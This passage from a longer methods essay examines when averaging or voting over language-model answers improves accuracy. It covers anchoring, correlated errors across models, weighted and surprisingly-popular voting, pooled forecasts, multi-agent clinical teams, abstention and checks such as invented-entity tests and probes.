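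People gain more from a second guess if they reconsider the question from a different premise. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried something similar by giving each of five different models its own template for breaking down a problem. The group's error fell by 4.6%, but the improvement was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of methods tested.

### Five estimates in one answer

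Asking for several estimates at once takes fewer calls than asking for one estimate repeatedly. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives an example with GPT-6.1 Sol. The prompt described Tomasz, a keen hiker and birdwatcher, and asked for the probability that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, the model gave 2%. Asked in a separate call for five estimates with weights, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted mean of 1.925%.

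The model writes each of these five numbers with the earlier ones already in its context, so they are not independent samples. The list about Tomasz runs in ascending order and looks like a range built around 2%. Averaging such a list mostly recovers its central number. If that number is wrong, nothing in the procedure requires the others to fall on the opposite side of the true value.

Jhang tested six configurations of current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, and found no consistent benefit from asking for five estimates instead of one. In one test, the prompt stated that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the error by about 10 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and reduced it by about 4 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

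A later experiment gave four models problems whose exact answers can be calculated. Some required combining a prior probability with new evidence, and others required combining the success rates of two groups. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Request | Prior and evidence | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Five weighted estimates | 10.51 | 2.13 |
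| Arithmetic steps, then one number | 0.76 | 0.00 |

Averaging five estimates gave larger errors than a single estimate on the first kind of problem and much smaller errors on the second. Asking the model to weight its estimates raised the error by 2 to 3 points on both. It also added almost 4 points to the gap between the answers given when groups were described by their successes and those given when the same groups were described by their failures. The error rose because the model wrote less accurate estimates when asked for weights. Replacing the weighted average with a plain mean of the same five numbers changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. Working through the arithmetic gave smaller errors than any kind of list, but this is possible only when the prompt contains the facts needed for a calculation.

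A single answer can still be better for estimating a whole distribution, such as the public's answers to a survey question. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer each of 100 survey questions as 100 different people, and also to estimate the percentages directly in one reply. They compared both results with real survey data. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, the pooled answers scored 0.46 and the direct reply 0.22. GPT-4o's repeated samples varied far less than real people's answers, so they poorly reflected even the information the model could give when asked directly.

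### Numbers in the prompt

People and models also shift their estimates towards numbers they have just read, even irrelevant ones, an effect called anchoring. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) examined the probabilities that six open-weight models assigned to possible answers. Reading a number mostly shifted probability towards it, by amounts that varied widely between models.

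Jhang measured the effect by putting a number 1.5 times too high or too low in the prompt as an anchor and stating that it came from a random-number generator. An index of 0 means that the estimates did not move, and 1 means that they moved by the same proportion as the anchors. When asked for one number, Qwen3-8B scored 0.95, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored close to zero. Asking for five estimates reduced Qwen3-8B's score to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

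Suppose the true value is 400, so that the anchors are 600 and 267. With an index of 0.95, an estimate made after reading 600 is about 2.2 times as high as one made after reading 267. Averaging a hundred samples from either prompt would give a precise figure, but the figure from the prompt with 267 would be less than half the other. The anchor shifts every sample from a prompt in the same direction, so the shift is part of the bias and averaging doesn't remove it. Someone who noticed the irrelevant number could vary it between samples so that some of the shifts cancel.

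Resistance to an anchor doesn't show that an estimate is right. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports that Owusu and Feldman found that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, and that models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. This is a problem for averaging because low confidence also makes samples scatter, which gives people a reason to average them.

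### Repeated forecasts

Forecasting systems often run the same model several times and average the probabilities. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) collected three forecasts per model on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament, such as whether Greenland would announce a date for an independence referendum. They conclude that another forecast from the same model adds only a fraction of what one from an equally skilled but less similar model would add.

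One reason may be that they gathered the research for each question in advance, so repeated runs read the same evidence. The study is small, and because it allowed at most three forecasts from any model in each group of five, it can't show how five forecasts from the best single model would have performed.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which each run does its own research. Because single runs were very unstable, the system combines several, and a supervising model searches for more information where they disagree. That search can correct a mistake that would remain if the answers were only averaged.

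The combined forecasts were still too cautious. An event with a true probability of about 85% might get a forecast of 60%. If every run's forecast is too close to 50%, their average is too, so the system adds a separate correction that pushes probabilities away from 50%.

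## Combining different models

A different model might not repeat the same errors, especially if another company built it and trained it on other text. As long as the models' mistakes differ, opposite biases can cancel in a mean, and a false date that one model always gives can lose a vote to the true date that several others give.

### How often two models make the same mistake

Multiple-choice tests make it easy to see whether two wrong answers match. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and 349 on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

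The Helm questions have three distractors each, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine distractors, so the chance rate is about 13%, and the average pair matched 42% of the time.

On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer raised the match rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. But two Helm models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, matched on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. A buyer who picks two brands for variety may therefore get nearly the same model twice.

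More accurate models also matched more often. On Helm, if both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the match rate was about 13 points higher, after allowing for shared developers. On the Hugging Face questions, it was about 5 points higher.

Besides the match rate, a vote's reliability depends on how often the models fail on the same questions, which can be more often than chance. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent and they choose among the wrong options at random, about 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If instead half of each model's errors fall on questions the other also misses, and their answers match on 60% of those questions, about 8% of the agreed answers are wrong.

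Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than chance without having learned the same falsehood, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone and some answer keys are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and found that every pair matched on wrong answers more often than chance. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer that the key marked wrong. For six of those questions, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

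Questions with faulty answer keys make up a larger share of the questions a strong model fails, so they could also explain part of the higher match rate among accurate models. They are unlikely to explain most of it. Bradley regards the seven questions as exceptional, and all 37 models missed the same 160 questions. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer on each of those ranged from about a quarter to all of them.

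### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A vote among models can fail when they share the same errors. In a test on a narrower subject, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models without web access 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

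That figure is not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%, because Manrique and colleagues don't report how often models would match by chance. They may also have included questions that only one model missed, where a match was automatic. When they took a vote among the 15 models, the most common answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

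Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models on Colombian law. The average model scored about 75%, so someone who would otherwise have picked a model at random would gain nearly 10 points on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows that Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best model for the subject.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues infer that the group "knows" the answer but that voting fails to recover it. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Some of the correct minority answers were probably lucky guesses, and no rule for combining answers could reliably pick those out.

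### Teams that beat their best member

Till and colleagues report better results from a method they call consortium voting. A team of models together generates about 40 answers per question, and the most common answer is chosen. They compared each team with each of its members answering alone the same number of times, so that the team had no advantage from drawing more answers. The 15 models had between 6 billion and 141 billion parameters, and the 11 tasks included grade-school mathematics, graduate-level science, anatomy, law and common misconceptions.

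They selected 586 teams whose members had similar, fairly high scores on a separate set of tasks. On average, a team's accuracy was 1.3% higher than its best member's and 3.7% higher than its median member's. These are relative gains, so if a team's best member scored 75%, the team would score about 76%. Of the 586 teams, 92% were more accurate than their best member. However, the teams all draw on the same 15 models, so they are far from being 586 independent tests.

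The Colombian vote gave a model that was right 58% of the time the same weight as one that was right 91% of the time. Till and colleagues' selected teams had no such gap in accuracy. A strong model gains little from being combined with much weaker ones. Even among similarly accurate models, one that is right about an obscure subject can be outvoted by several that give the same false answer.

Pooling answers from different models can also expose an error that one model repeats consistently. Suppose one model gives a birthday as 3 July in all of 20 samples and another gives 15 June in all of 20. Each model's semantic entropy is zero, so neither set of answers triggers a warning. The 40 answers together have an entropy of 0.69 because the two dates differ, so at least one model is wrong. Till and colleagues call this measure consortium entropy. In the selected teams, its AUROC for detecting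 wrong answers was 1.8% higher than the best member's and 5.6% higher than the median member's. The benefit was less reliable in teams chosen for similar strength alone, because weaker models often contradicted correct answers.

A group can also abstain when it has no clear majority, as in the multiplication experiment by Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues. They tested the same rule on 500 hospital reports about heart patients, using copies of Llama 3 8B to extract facts such as how severely a patient's mitral valve leaked. A single copy got this right 70% of the time and a plain vote 74%. With a strict agreement threshold, 93% of the answers given were right, but the group answered fewer questions. A group of different models using this rule would withhold a false answer that one member always repeats, unless enough of the others shared it.

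### Giving some models more weight

A weighted vote can reduce the harm done by weak members. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weight for a model that is right with probability x on questions with K options:

weight = ln[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)]

With four options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.3, one that is right 70% of the time gets 1.9, and a random guesser gets zero. Two 70% models that agree therefore narrowly outvote one 90% model. Ai and colleagues prove that no other rule using the same information is more accurate if the models' answers are independent given the correct answer.

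Calculating a model's accuracy normally requires an answer key. Ai and colleagues avoid this by estimating accuracy from how often the models agree, since accurate models tend to agree. They tested the method on a team of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The test datasets were MMLU, which consists of exam questions on many subjects; UltraFeedback, where the models predict which of two responses people would prefer; and ARMMAN, where they predict which women will drop out of a telephone programme on maternal health.

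| Task | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

Weighting improved on the plain vote every time and beat the best single model on two of the three tasks, though by only about half a point. Adding four weaker models to the group lowered the plain vote's accuracy on MMLU from 89.3% to 87.2%. Weighting recovered only part of that loss, so leaving the weaker models out worked better than giving them less weight.

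Ai and colleagues also looked at the MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same distractor. The correct answer can at best tie on these questions, so the plain vote was right only 17% of the time. Weighting raised this to 25%. Estimating accuracy from agreement also overrates models that share many errors, because they agree often.

Another way to recover a correct minority answer is the "surprisingly popular" rule, which Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed for human crowds in 2017. Each person gives an answer and predicts what others will say. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Someone who knows that the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg can expect many others to say Philadelphia, while those who say Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The rule can therefore pick Harrisburg even if more people say Philadelphia.

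Ai and colleagues adapted the rule to language models by working out the predictions from how the models' answers coincide across many questions. This version did worse than a plain vote. In a simulation with two options and four voters who were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, it scored 80% and the plain vote scored 85%. A reversed version, which uses the predictions that would go with the answers each model did not give, scored 90%. The reversed version also beat the plain vote on all three real tasks, but on MMLU and UltraFeedback it improved on the plain vote by less than weighting did.

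They suggest that the original rule has less to correct in language models because models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds. Kim and colleagues' match rates make that doubtful. The proof that a plain vote beats the surprisingly popular rule also assumes that errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. This excludes the shared misconceptions the rule was designed for, so the proof doesn't show that the rule would fail on questions where most models have the same misconception.

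When models write out their reasoning, a method for combining their answers can compare the reasoning instead of only counting the final answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) arranges the solutions in a tree that branches wherever two lines of reasoning diverge. An auditing model compares the next few steps on each branch and picks the better-supported one. The researchers trained the auditor on problems with known answers so that it would not simply follow the majority.

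With small Llama and Qwen models, the method beat a plain vote by about 3 points on average across four reasoning benchmarks. On grade-school maths problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it picked the correct answer 65% of the time. An ordinary judge model, which assessed the solutions without the tree, scored lower on average than the plain vote in three of the four team designs. Like other methods that check reasoning, it can't help when the answers are bare facts such as birthdays.

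### Pooled forecasts

Early evidence on pooled forecasts was encouraging. Douven recounts that in 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 12 language models to forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament. The accuracy of the models' median forecast was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people, though 31 questions are too few to detect a modest difference. The events were still in the future, so no model could have read the outcomes during training.

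Douven's own study, published in July 2026, used questions that already had answers. The 15 models ranged from Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.6, and the questions came from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money. Douven measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

N is the number of questions, p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

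If an event took place before a model's training text ended, the model may recall the outcome instead of forecasting it, a problem called training leakage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions settled before its training cutoff and on 44% of those settled later. Douven therefore also used a set of 94 questions settled after every model's cutoff.

Leakage had made the larger models look much better than they were. On the first set of 208 questions, most of them older, the mean forecast of five small models had a Brier score 36% higher than that of ten commercial models. On the clean questions, the gap was only 9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth.

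On the clean questions, the mean of all 15 forecasts scored 0.313 and the median 0.343, both worse than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. The mean was also no better than chance at ranking events that happened above events that didn't (AUROC 0.498). Every individual model scored worse than 0.25 too. Scores this poor require confident forecasts that are often wrong, and averaging could not correct the errors because many of the models were wrong in the same direction.

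A learned weighting did better, scoring 0.241. Douven fitted a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each model, to 160 older questions and then applied it to the clean ones. The regression beat the plain mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large gains on a minority of them.

Douven attributes the improvement to differences in the models' errors. Models whose errors were less correlated with the other models' errors tended to get larger weights, while a model's own accuracy made little difference to its weight. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from any of those nine models lowered the combined forecast.

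Much of the improvement may come simply from avoiding the confident mistakes that hurt the mean. Replacing the mean with a constant 50% would have lowered the score from 0.313 to 0.25, which is nearly 90% of the gain from the learned weights. Douven also found a formula that uses only Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 and scored 0.243. Its forecasts always stay between 27% and 73%, so it avoids such mistakes. The learned weights did add some information, since their AUROC of 0.633 was better than chance, but they beat a constant 50% by only 0.009.

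People betting on Manifold did far better than the models. On the 208 questions, the market's prices in August 2025, the month of the models' latest training cutoff, had a Brier score of 0.132. The models' mean scored 0.266, even with the help of leakage. Douven sees no conflict with Schoenegger's result, because the people in the tournament were mostly amateurs forecasting separately, whereas market traders choose questions they know about and react to one another's bets. Douven also told the models not to search the internet, so the scores don't measure how well pooled forecasts work when the models can read current news.

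### Crowds of people and models

If models make similar errors, adding people to the group may help more than adding another model. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) tested this with news headlines about age, ethnicity and gender. Some headlines were genuine, and in others the researchers had swapped the social groups, for example changing "men" to "women" and "women" to "men" in a headline about men being better off. Eighteen models and many people judged how likely each headline was to be real.

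All 18 models were more accurate than the average person, but their errors were much more alike than people's. Abels and Lenaerts measured this with the Q-statistic, which is 0 if two judges' errors are independent and approaches 1 if the judges tend to be right and wrong on the same headlines. It averaged 0.855 between models and 0.387 between people.

The table shows the accuracy of groups of eight. The weights vary by topic, so one person's judgement might count for more on gender than on age. The researchers chose the models for their high MMLU scores.

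| Group of eight | Simple average | Weights by topic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 75% |
| Models | 65% | 75% |
| People and models | 68% | 81% |

With simple averaging, no group matched GPT-4o, the best single model, which was right 72% of the time. Weighting produced larger gains than mixing did, but it requires headlines already known to be true or false. People gained the most from weighting, probably because their errors differed enough for it to help.

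Simple averaging also preserved the models' social bias. For genuine headlines about ethnicity, the models' average judgement favoured good news about white people over good news about African Americans by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. All 18 models showed this bias. The gap was 0.17 in people's judgements and 0.04 in those of the weighted mixed group.

The study used a single set of headlines, and newer versions have since replaced the models it tested, so the exact gains may not carry over. Human judgements also cost far more than another model's answer. Abels and Lenaerts mention a cheaper combination from Schoenegger and colleagues, who found that models forecast more accurately after seeing the median forecast of a human crowd.

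### Teams that write one text

A vote needs answers that match, and medical explanations and legal memos are too long to match. Developers instead have several agents, each a model with its own instructions, write drafts and discuss them before one agent writes the final text. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) compared single models with three such designs. In the panel, three specialist agents answer separately and a moderator keeps only the conclusions that at least two support. In the debate, three agents read one another's responses and revise their own. In the hierarchy, three agents propose answers, three others refine them, and a seventh writes the result.

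The study tested four models on three clinical tasks with 200 items each, including medical exam questions and questions about hospital discharge notes. All agents in a team ran on the same model. A separate judge model checked each explanation claim by claim against reference material.

A team of models can pick the right answer more often than a single model while giving more false reasons for it. Teams beat the single model on the task in 23 of 36 comparisons, but their explanations were not generally more reliable. Hallucination changed by a statistically clear amount in only 12 comparisons. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, across the other three models.

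Going from three agents to seven made almost no difference, raising the rate of factual errors in the exam explanations by an average of half a percentage point. All the agents ran on the same model, so this result can't show how seven different models would do.

Changing the model that wrote the final text had a much larger effect. When Llama 3.2 3B filled every position in the hierarchy, reference material contradicted 14.8% of the claims in its exam explanations. Jang and colleagues kept the same drafts but had GPT-5.4-mini write the final version, and the rate fell to 4.4%. GPT-5.4-mini alone had a rate of 4.2%, so adding the six other agents did not measurably lower that rate.

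The rate was also low, at 3.1%, when the strong model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote the drafts and the weak one, Llama 3.2 3B, wrote the final version. It was high only when the weak model did both jobs. A developer with one strong model and several weak ones could use the strong one for either job, but using it alone would probably work about as well.

The panel's two-of-three rule resembles a vote on each conclusion. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, it reduced claims that the references contradicted from 5.6% to 4.9%, but claims that the references neither confirmed nor refuted rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. Some of those extra claims may be true, since the references don't cover all of medicine, but a doctor reading the explanation would have more statements to check.

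Jang and colleagues also showed each model the errors that the judge had found in that model's explanations and asked it to try again. GPT-5.4-mini cut its contradicted claims by 53%, while Llama 3.2 3B showed no clear improvement. This difference may explain why only GPT-5.4-mini benefited from teamwork, although agents in a team must find the errors themselves, which is harder.

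## How to tell whether an averaged number rests on knowledge

An average doesn't show what answers went into it, even when it is reported with an interval. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times how many people a small engineering firm employs. In 70 samples the model replies "I don't know." The other 30 contain figures with a mean of 520 and a standard deviation of 150, so the researcher reports 520, with a 95% interval of 466 to 574. If all 100 samples had contained figures, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 274, the interval would have been the same. The report omits the 70 abstentions, which are the strongest sign that the model has no figure for this firm.

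A vote over the same samples would have returned "I don't know", but a mean has to be a number, so the programmer must decide how to handle abstentions. If the program records them as zeros, as in the Tesla revenue example, the mean falls to 156 and the median to zero. If it repeats the question until it gets a number, it needs about 333 calls to collect 100 figures. The interval then narrows to about 491 to 549, and the data file contains no abstentions.

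### Formats that allow only a number

Some prompts don't allow the model to abstain. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, had models imitate shoppers and told them to return only two numbers, one for the brand they would buy and one for the number of packs. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), replies had to begin with a whole number from 0 to 5. The program logged any reply it couldn't read, tried again, and averaged ten ratings per question. That does little harm when a model is playing a character whose opinions have no right answer. But if the same code were used to ask for staff numbers, it would try again whenever the model abstained and include the number it eventually got in the average.

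Keeping only the final number can also discard doubts the model wrote down. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. In one example, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. They often gave a definite final answer even when their written reasoning expressed uncertainty.

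The simplest remedy is to let the model answer "unknown" and count how often it does. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written instruction increased abstention but didn't solve the problem. The models they tested are now old, but the larger ones were hardly better at abstaining than the smaller ones, so a low count of "unknown" is weak evidence that a model has the answer.

### Six checks and their costs

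The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding. The costs assume 100 samples for the original question.

| Check | Confabulation | Stable error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report abstentions and the full spread | Often caught | Missed | Almost nothing, since the samples exist |
| Ask about invented entities | Often caught | Mostly missed | 1,000 more calls for ten invented names |
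| Ask similar questions with known answers | Caught for the type of question | Caught if the errors share a direction | Dozens of verified answers, plus the calls |
| Reword the question | Often caught | Caught only if the wording causes it | 100 more calls per wording |
| Require a source and open it | Caught | Caught, unless the source is wrong | A person's time for every figure |
| Use a probe | Partly caught | Partly caught | Access to a model's internals and labelled examples |

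### Abstentions and spread

For the engineering firm, an honest report would include how many samples gave a figure (30 of 100), the range of the middle half of those figures (about 420 to 620), the lowest and highest figures, and the number of repeated calls. A histogram would be even better, because figures clustered around, say, 50 and 900 can have a mean that is far from all of them.

A narrow spread is poor evidence of accuracy, though a wide one is a reason for doubt. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) tested this by having six models answer 60 opinion questions as simulated survey respondents from 12 countries. Zerhoudi compared the estimated differences between countries with real survey results and counted an estimate as wrong if it was off by more than ten percentage points.

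For five of the six models, the spread of a model's own samples was barely better than chance at identifying its wrong estimates, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58. Disagreement among the six models scored 0.75 to 0.80 on the same estimates. Pooling the sampling spreads of all six worked about as well as disagreement for finding errors in their combined estimate. So spread contains some information about error, but a researcher who samples only one model may get very little of it.

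Numerical predictions in chemistry give a similar result. *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026) asked models to predict each molecule's properties three times. In some tests, the three predictions were identical for up to a third of the molecules. In the median test, adding the spread of the predictions to the models' stated uncertainty did not improve the match between uncertainty and error.

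Researchers sometimes report this kind of steadiness as reassurance. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) made three forecasts for each of 6,075 responses to a survey of finance chiefs and used their mean. About 96% of the variance was between responses, and 4% was between repeated calls for the same response. A fourth call would therefore change the mean little, but all three forecasts could still be wrong.

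### Asking about something that does not exist

A model has no facts about an invented firm, so it can base its answer only on the wording of the question and on what such firms are usually like. The researcher could invent ten plausible names for firms in the same town and industry, search for each to check that no real firm uses it, and ask the model about each one 100 times. If the answers for the invented firms average 495 employees, with a similar spread and a similar share of abstentions, the real firm's name had almost no effect on the estimate of 520.

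*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested how readily models accept invented names. Some combined words from the names of real species and medicines, while language models made up others, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. GPT-4o treated 42% of the invented things as real, compared with 7% for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and 86% for Mistral 7B.

The wording of a question affects how often a model treats an invented term as real. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, built 62,411 nonexistent terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated a term as real 6% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 42% of the time when asked what it meant, which presumes that it exists. Questions about when a term originated, the closest of these to a request for a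 number, got an answer 14% of the time. The question about an invented firm should therefore presume as much as the question about the real one.

Neither benchmark averaged numerical answers, so comparing two averages goes beyond what they tested. Jung and Gonen offer some support for using invented names as stand-ins for obscure real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare real ones, but at only 0.31 with abstention on common ones.

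Fan and colleagues found that models guess more readily about obscure real things than about invented ones, so the rates can still differ. Failing this check is therefore strong evidence against an average, but passing it is only weak evidence in its favour. The check also does little to reveal an outdated staff figure learned from an old web page, since the invented firms have no such page.

*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) starts from the related principle that uncertainty should grow as the prompt contains less information. The researcher could also remove the firm's name and ask only about "an engineering firm" in that town. If the answers vary no more than before, the original spread did not measure how much the model knew about the firm.

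### Questions with known answers

To measure bias, the researcher needs true values from outside the model. They might find 40 similar firms with verified staff numbers and put each through the same procedure, including the same treatment of abstentions. The average error across these firms estimates the bias. If the 95% intervals are reliable, about 38 of the 40 should contain the true number. If only 11 do, the researcher shouldn't trust the interval of 466 to 574 either.

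If the estimates for the 40 firms are 30% too high on average, the researcher can divide 520 by 1.3 and get 400. How much that helps depends on how alike the errors are. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, work out the simplest case, in which someone subtracts the error on one known question from the estimate for another. If the two errors are typically the same size and have a correlation of r, then:

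squared error after correction = 2(1 − r) × squared error before

At a correlation of 0.8, the correction removes 60% of the squared error. At 0.5 it leaves the error unchanged, and below 0.5 it makes the estimate worse.

In Zerhoudi's survey data, measuring the models' bias on each question in seven countries and subtracting it in the other five cut the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Subtracting biases measured on unrelated questions instead raised the error to 24.6 points. The correction did not change how much the models disagreed, so nobody could have found this error by measuring their disagreement.

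Known answers can also help correct a model's intervals. *LLMs are Overconfident* does this with conformal prediction, which uses the model's errors on known questions to set a width that would have contained the stated share of true values. The adjusted intervals reach their stated coverage across similar questions, but coverage isn't guaranteed for any single question. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that most of the error shared by a model's samples was specific to the individual question, and a correction based on other questions can't remove that part.

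The known answers should be ones the model is unlikely to have memorised. Bang and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2's estimates on the General Social Survey, a much-cited American survey, were as accurate as a random sample of 345 people. On six other survey programmes, its estimates were as accurate as random samples of 13 to 79 people. The gap could be explained by the American survey's results appearing in the model's training data. If so, a test on that survey would understate the model's bias on new questions.

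### Rewording, and opening the source

Rewording the question shows whether an average depends on an accident of the prompt, such as an irrelevant number. A researcher might ask for "staff", "employees" and "people on the payroll", and reorder the details. In Moon and colleagues' shopping study, giving the same facts about a shopper as a structured list instead of a sentence raised the correlation between the models' and the people's choices from 0.72 to 0.80. But Bang and colleagues found that rewording hardly changed the accuracy of survey estimates. An average that stays about the same after rewording may still reflect a misconception that every version of the question brings out.

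A researcher can ask the model for a source and check it independently. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) treats the author, title, journal, year and identifier of a citation as details a model can invent separately, so a real title may come with a false year. The researcher also needs to check that the cited page contains the number, because most of the errors that remained with web search in HalluHard came with citations to real sources.

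Sources also show how much evidence supports an average. If 100 samples all cite the same directory entry, the researcher has one piece of evidence, and a typo in that entry would appear in every sample.

When the user supplies the document, it helps to ask the model for the exact sentence containing the figure and then search the file for it. A file can fail to upload without warning. Hetzscholdt's October 2026 essay *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, written by Claude, cites OpenAI tests that removed images from the prompt. OpenAI's o3 model still answered questions about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

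### Probes

Tan and colleagues found that a probe of a model's internal activity can detect some of the errors that every sample repeats. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) gives one reason to expect this, reporting that reasoning models contain internal information about whether a problem can be solved, even when they answer one that can't be.

A probe's usefulness here depends on what it was trained to predict. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained probes to predict the mean, median and spread of a model's own samples before it had written any digits. The probes worked well with Llama 2 7B on series of numbers, and they make sampling unnecessary. But for the engineering firm, such a probe would at best report a mean of 520 and a standard deviation of 150. It measures the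 scatter of the model's answers, so, like the samples, it can't show whether the mean rests on knowledge.

A probe for errors must be trained on answers that someone has marked right or wrong. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that such probes reached AUROC scores of 0.90 to 0.93 on TruthfulQA's misconception questions and outperformed detectors based on repeated samples.

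Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, got a much less favourable result on 500 trivia questions. In every model they tested with 410 million parameters or more, the probability the model gave to its own answer detected errors better than a probe did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability scored 0.75 and the probe 0.67. The kind of question may explain part of the difference, since a model can give a common misconception a high probability. The small training set may also have weakened the probes. Roy and colleagues then pushed each model's internal state along the direction the probe had found, but this corrected none of the wrong answers.

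Most commercial models don't expose their internals, so *Grounding Probes* (2026) feeds the documents and the finished answer to a second, open model and probes that model instead. The method scored 0.88 to 0.89, but it detects only claims that the supplied documents don't support, so it can't check a staff figure recalled from memory.

### Simulated survey respondents

Market researchers and social scientists average many model answers in place of people's, and they can compare these averages with real surveys. Studies cited in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) report that simulated samples vary less than real ones and can reduce groups to caricatures.

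Moon and colleagues compared the averages and spreads of models' answers with those from an unpublished 2010 Korean experiment, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. In the experiment, 52 people in their twenties said which instant noodles they would buy, and how many packs, under 12 promotions. Ten models answered the same questions in the role of those people. The model that best matched the average quantities was off by only 0.7 packs.

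The spread of that model's answers did not match the human one. Each answer would have to move by 1.8 packs on average to reproduce the human distribution. A manufacturer who looked only at the means would have missed this and concluded that the simulation worked. A simple baseline that ignores the promotions and uses the overall human distribution every time would have required moves of only 0.6 packs, and no model did as well. This baseline is hard to beat because it uses the human data and the promotions changed people's purchases only a little. On the choice of brand, the best model did beat it, with an average error of 5.5 percentage points compared with 18.

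Bang and colleagues make a qualified case for using models to simulate survey respondents. They count a model as worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. On 961 questions from older surveys, the best of 16 models was worth 23 people, and on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, it was worth 49. All 16 models combined were worth 25 and 50 people, respectively.

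Those values show how misleading an ordinary margin of error can be. If opinion divides 60 to 40, a researcher who generates 1,000 simulated answers would report a margin of about 3 percentage points. If those answers are only as informative as a survey of 23 people, the margin is really about 20 points.

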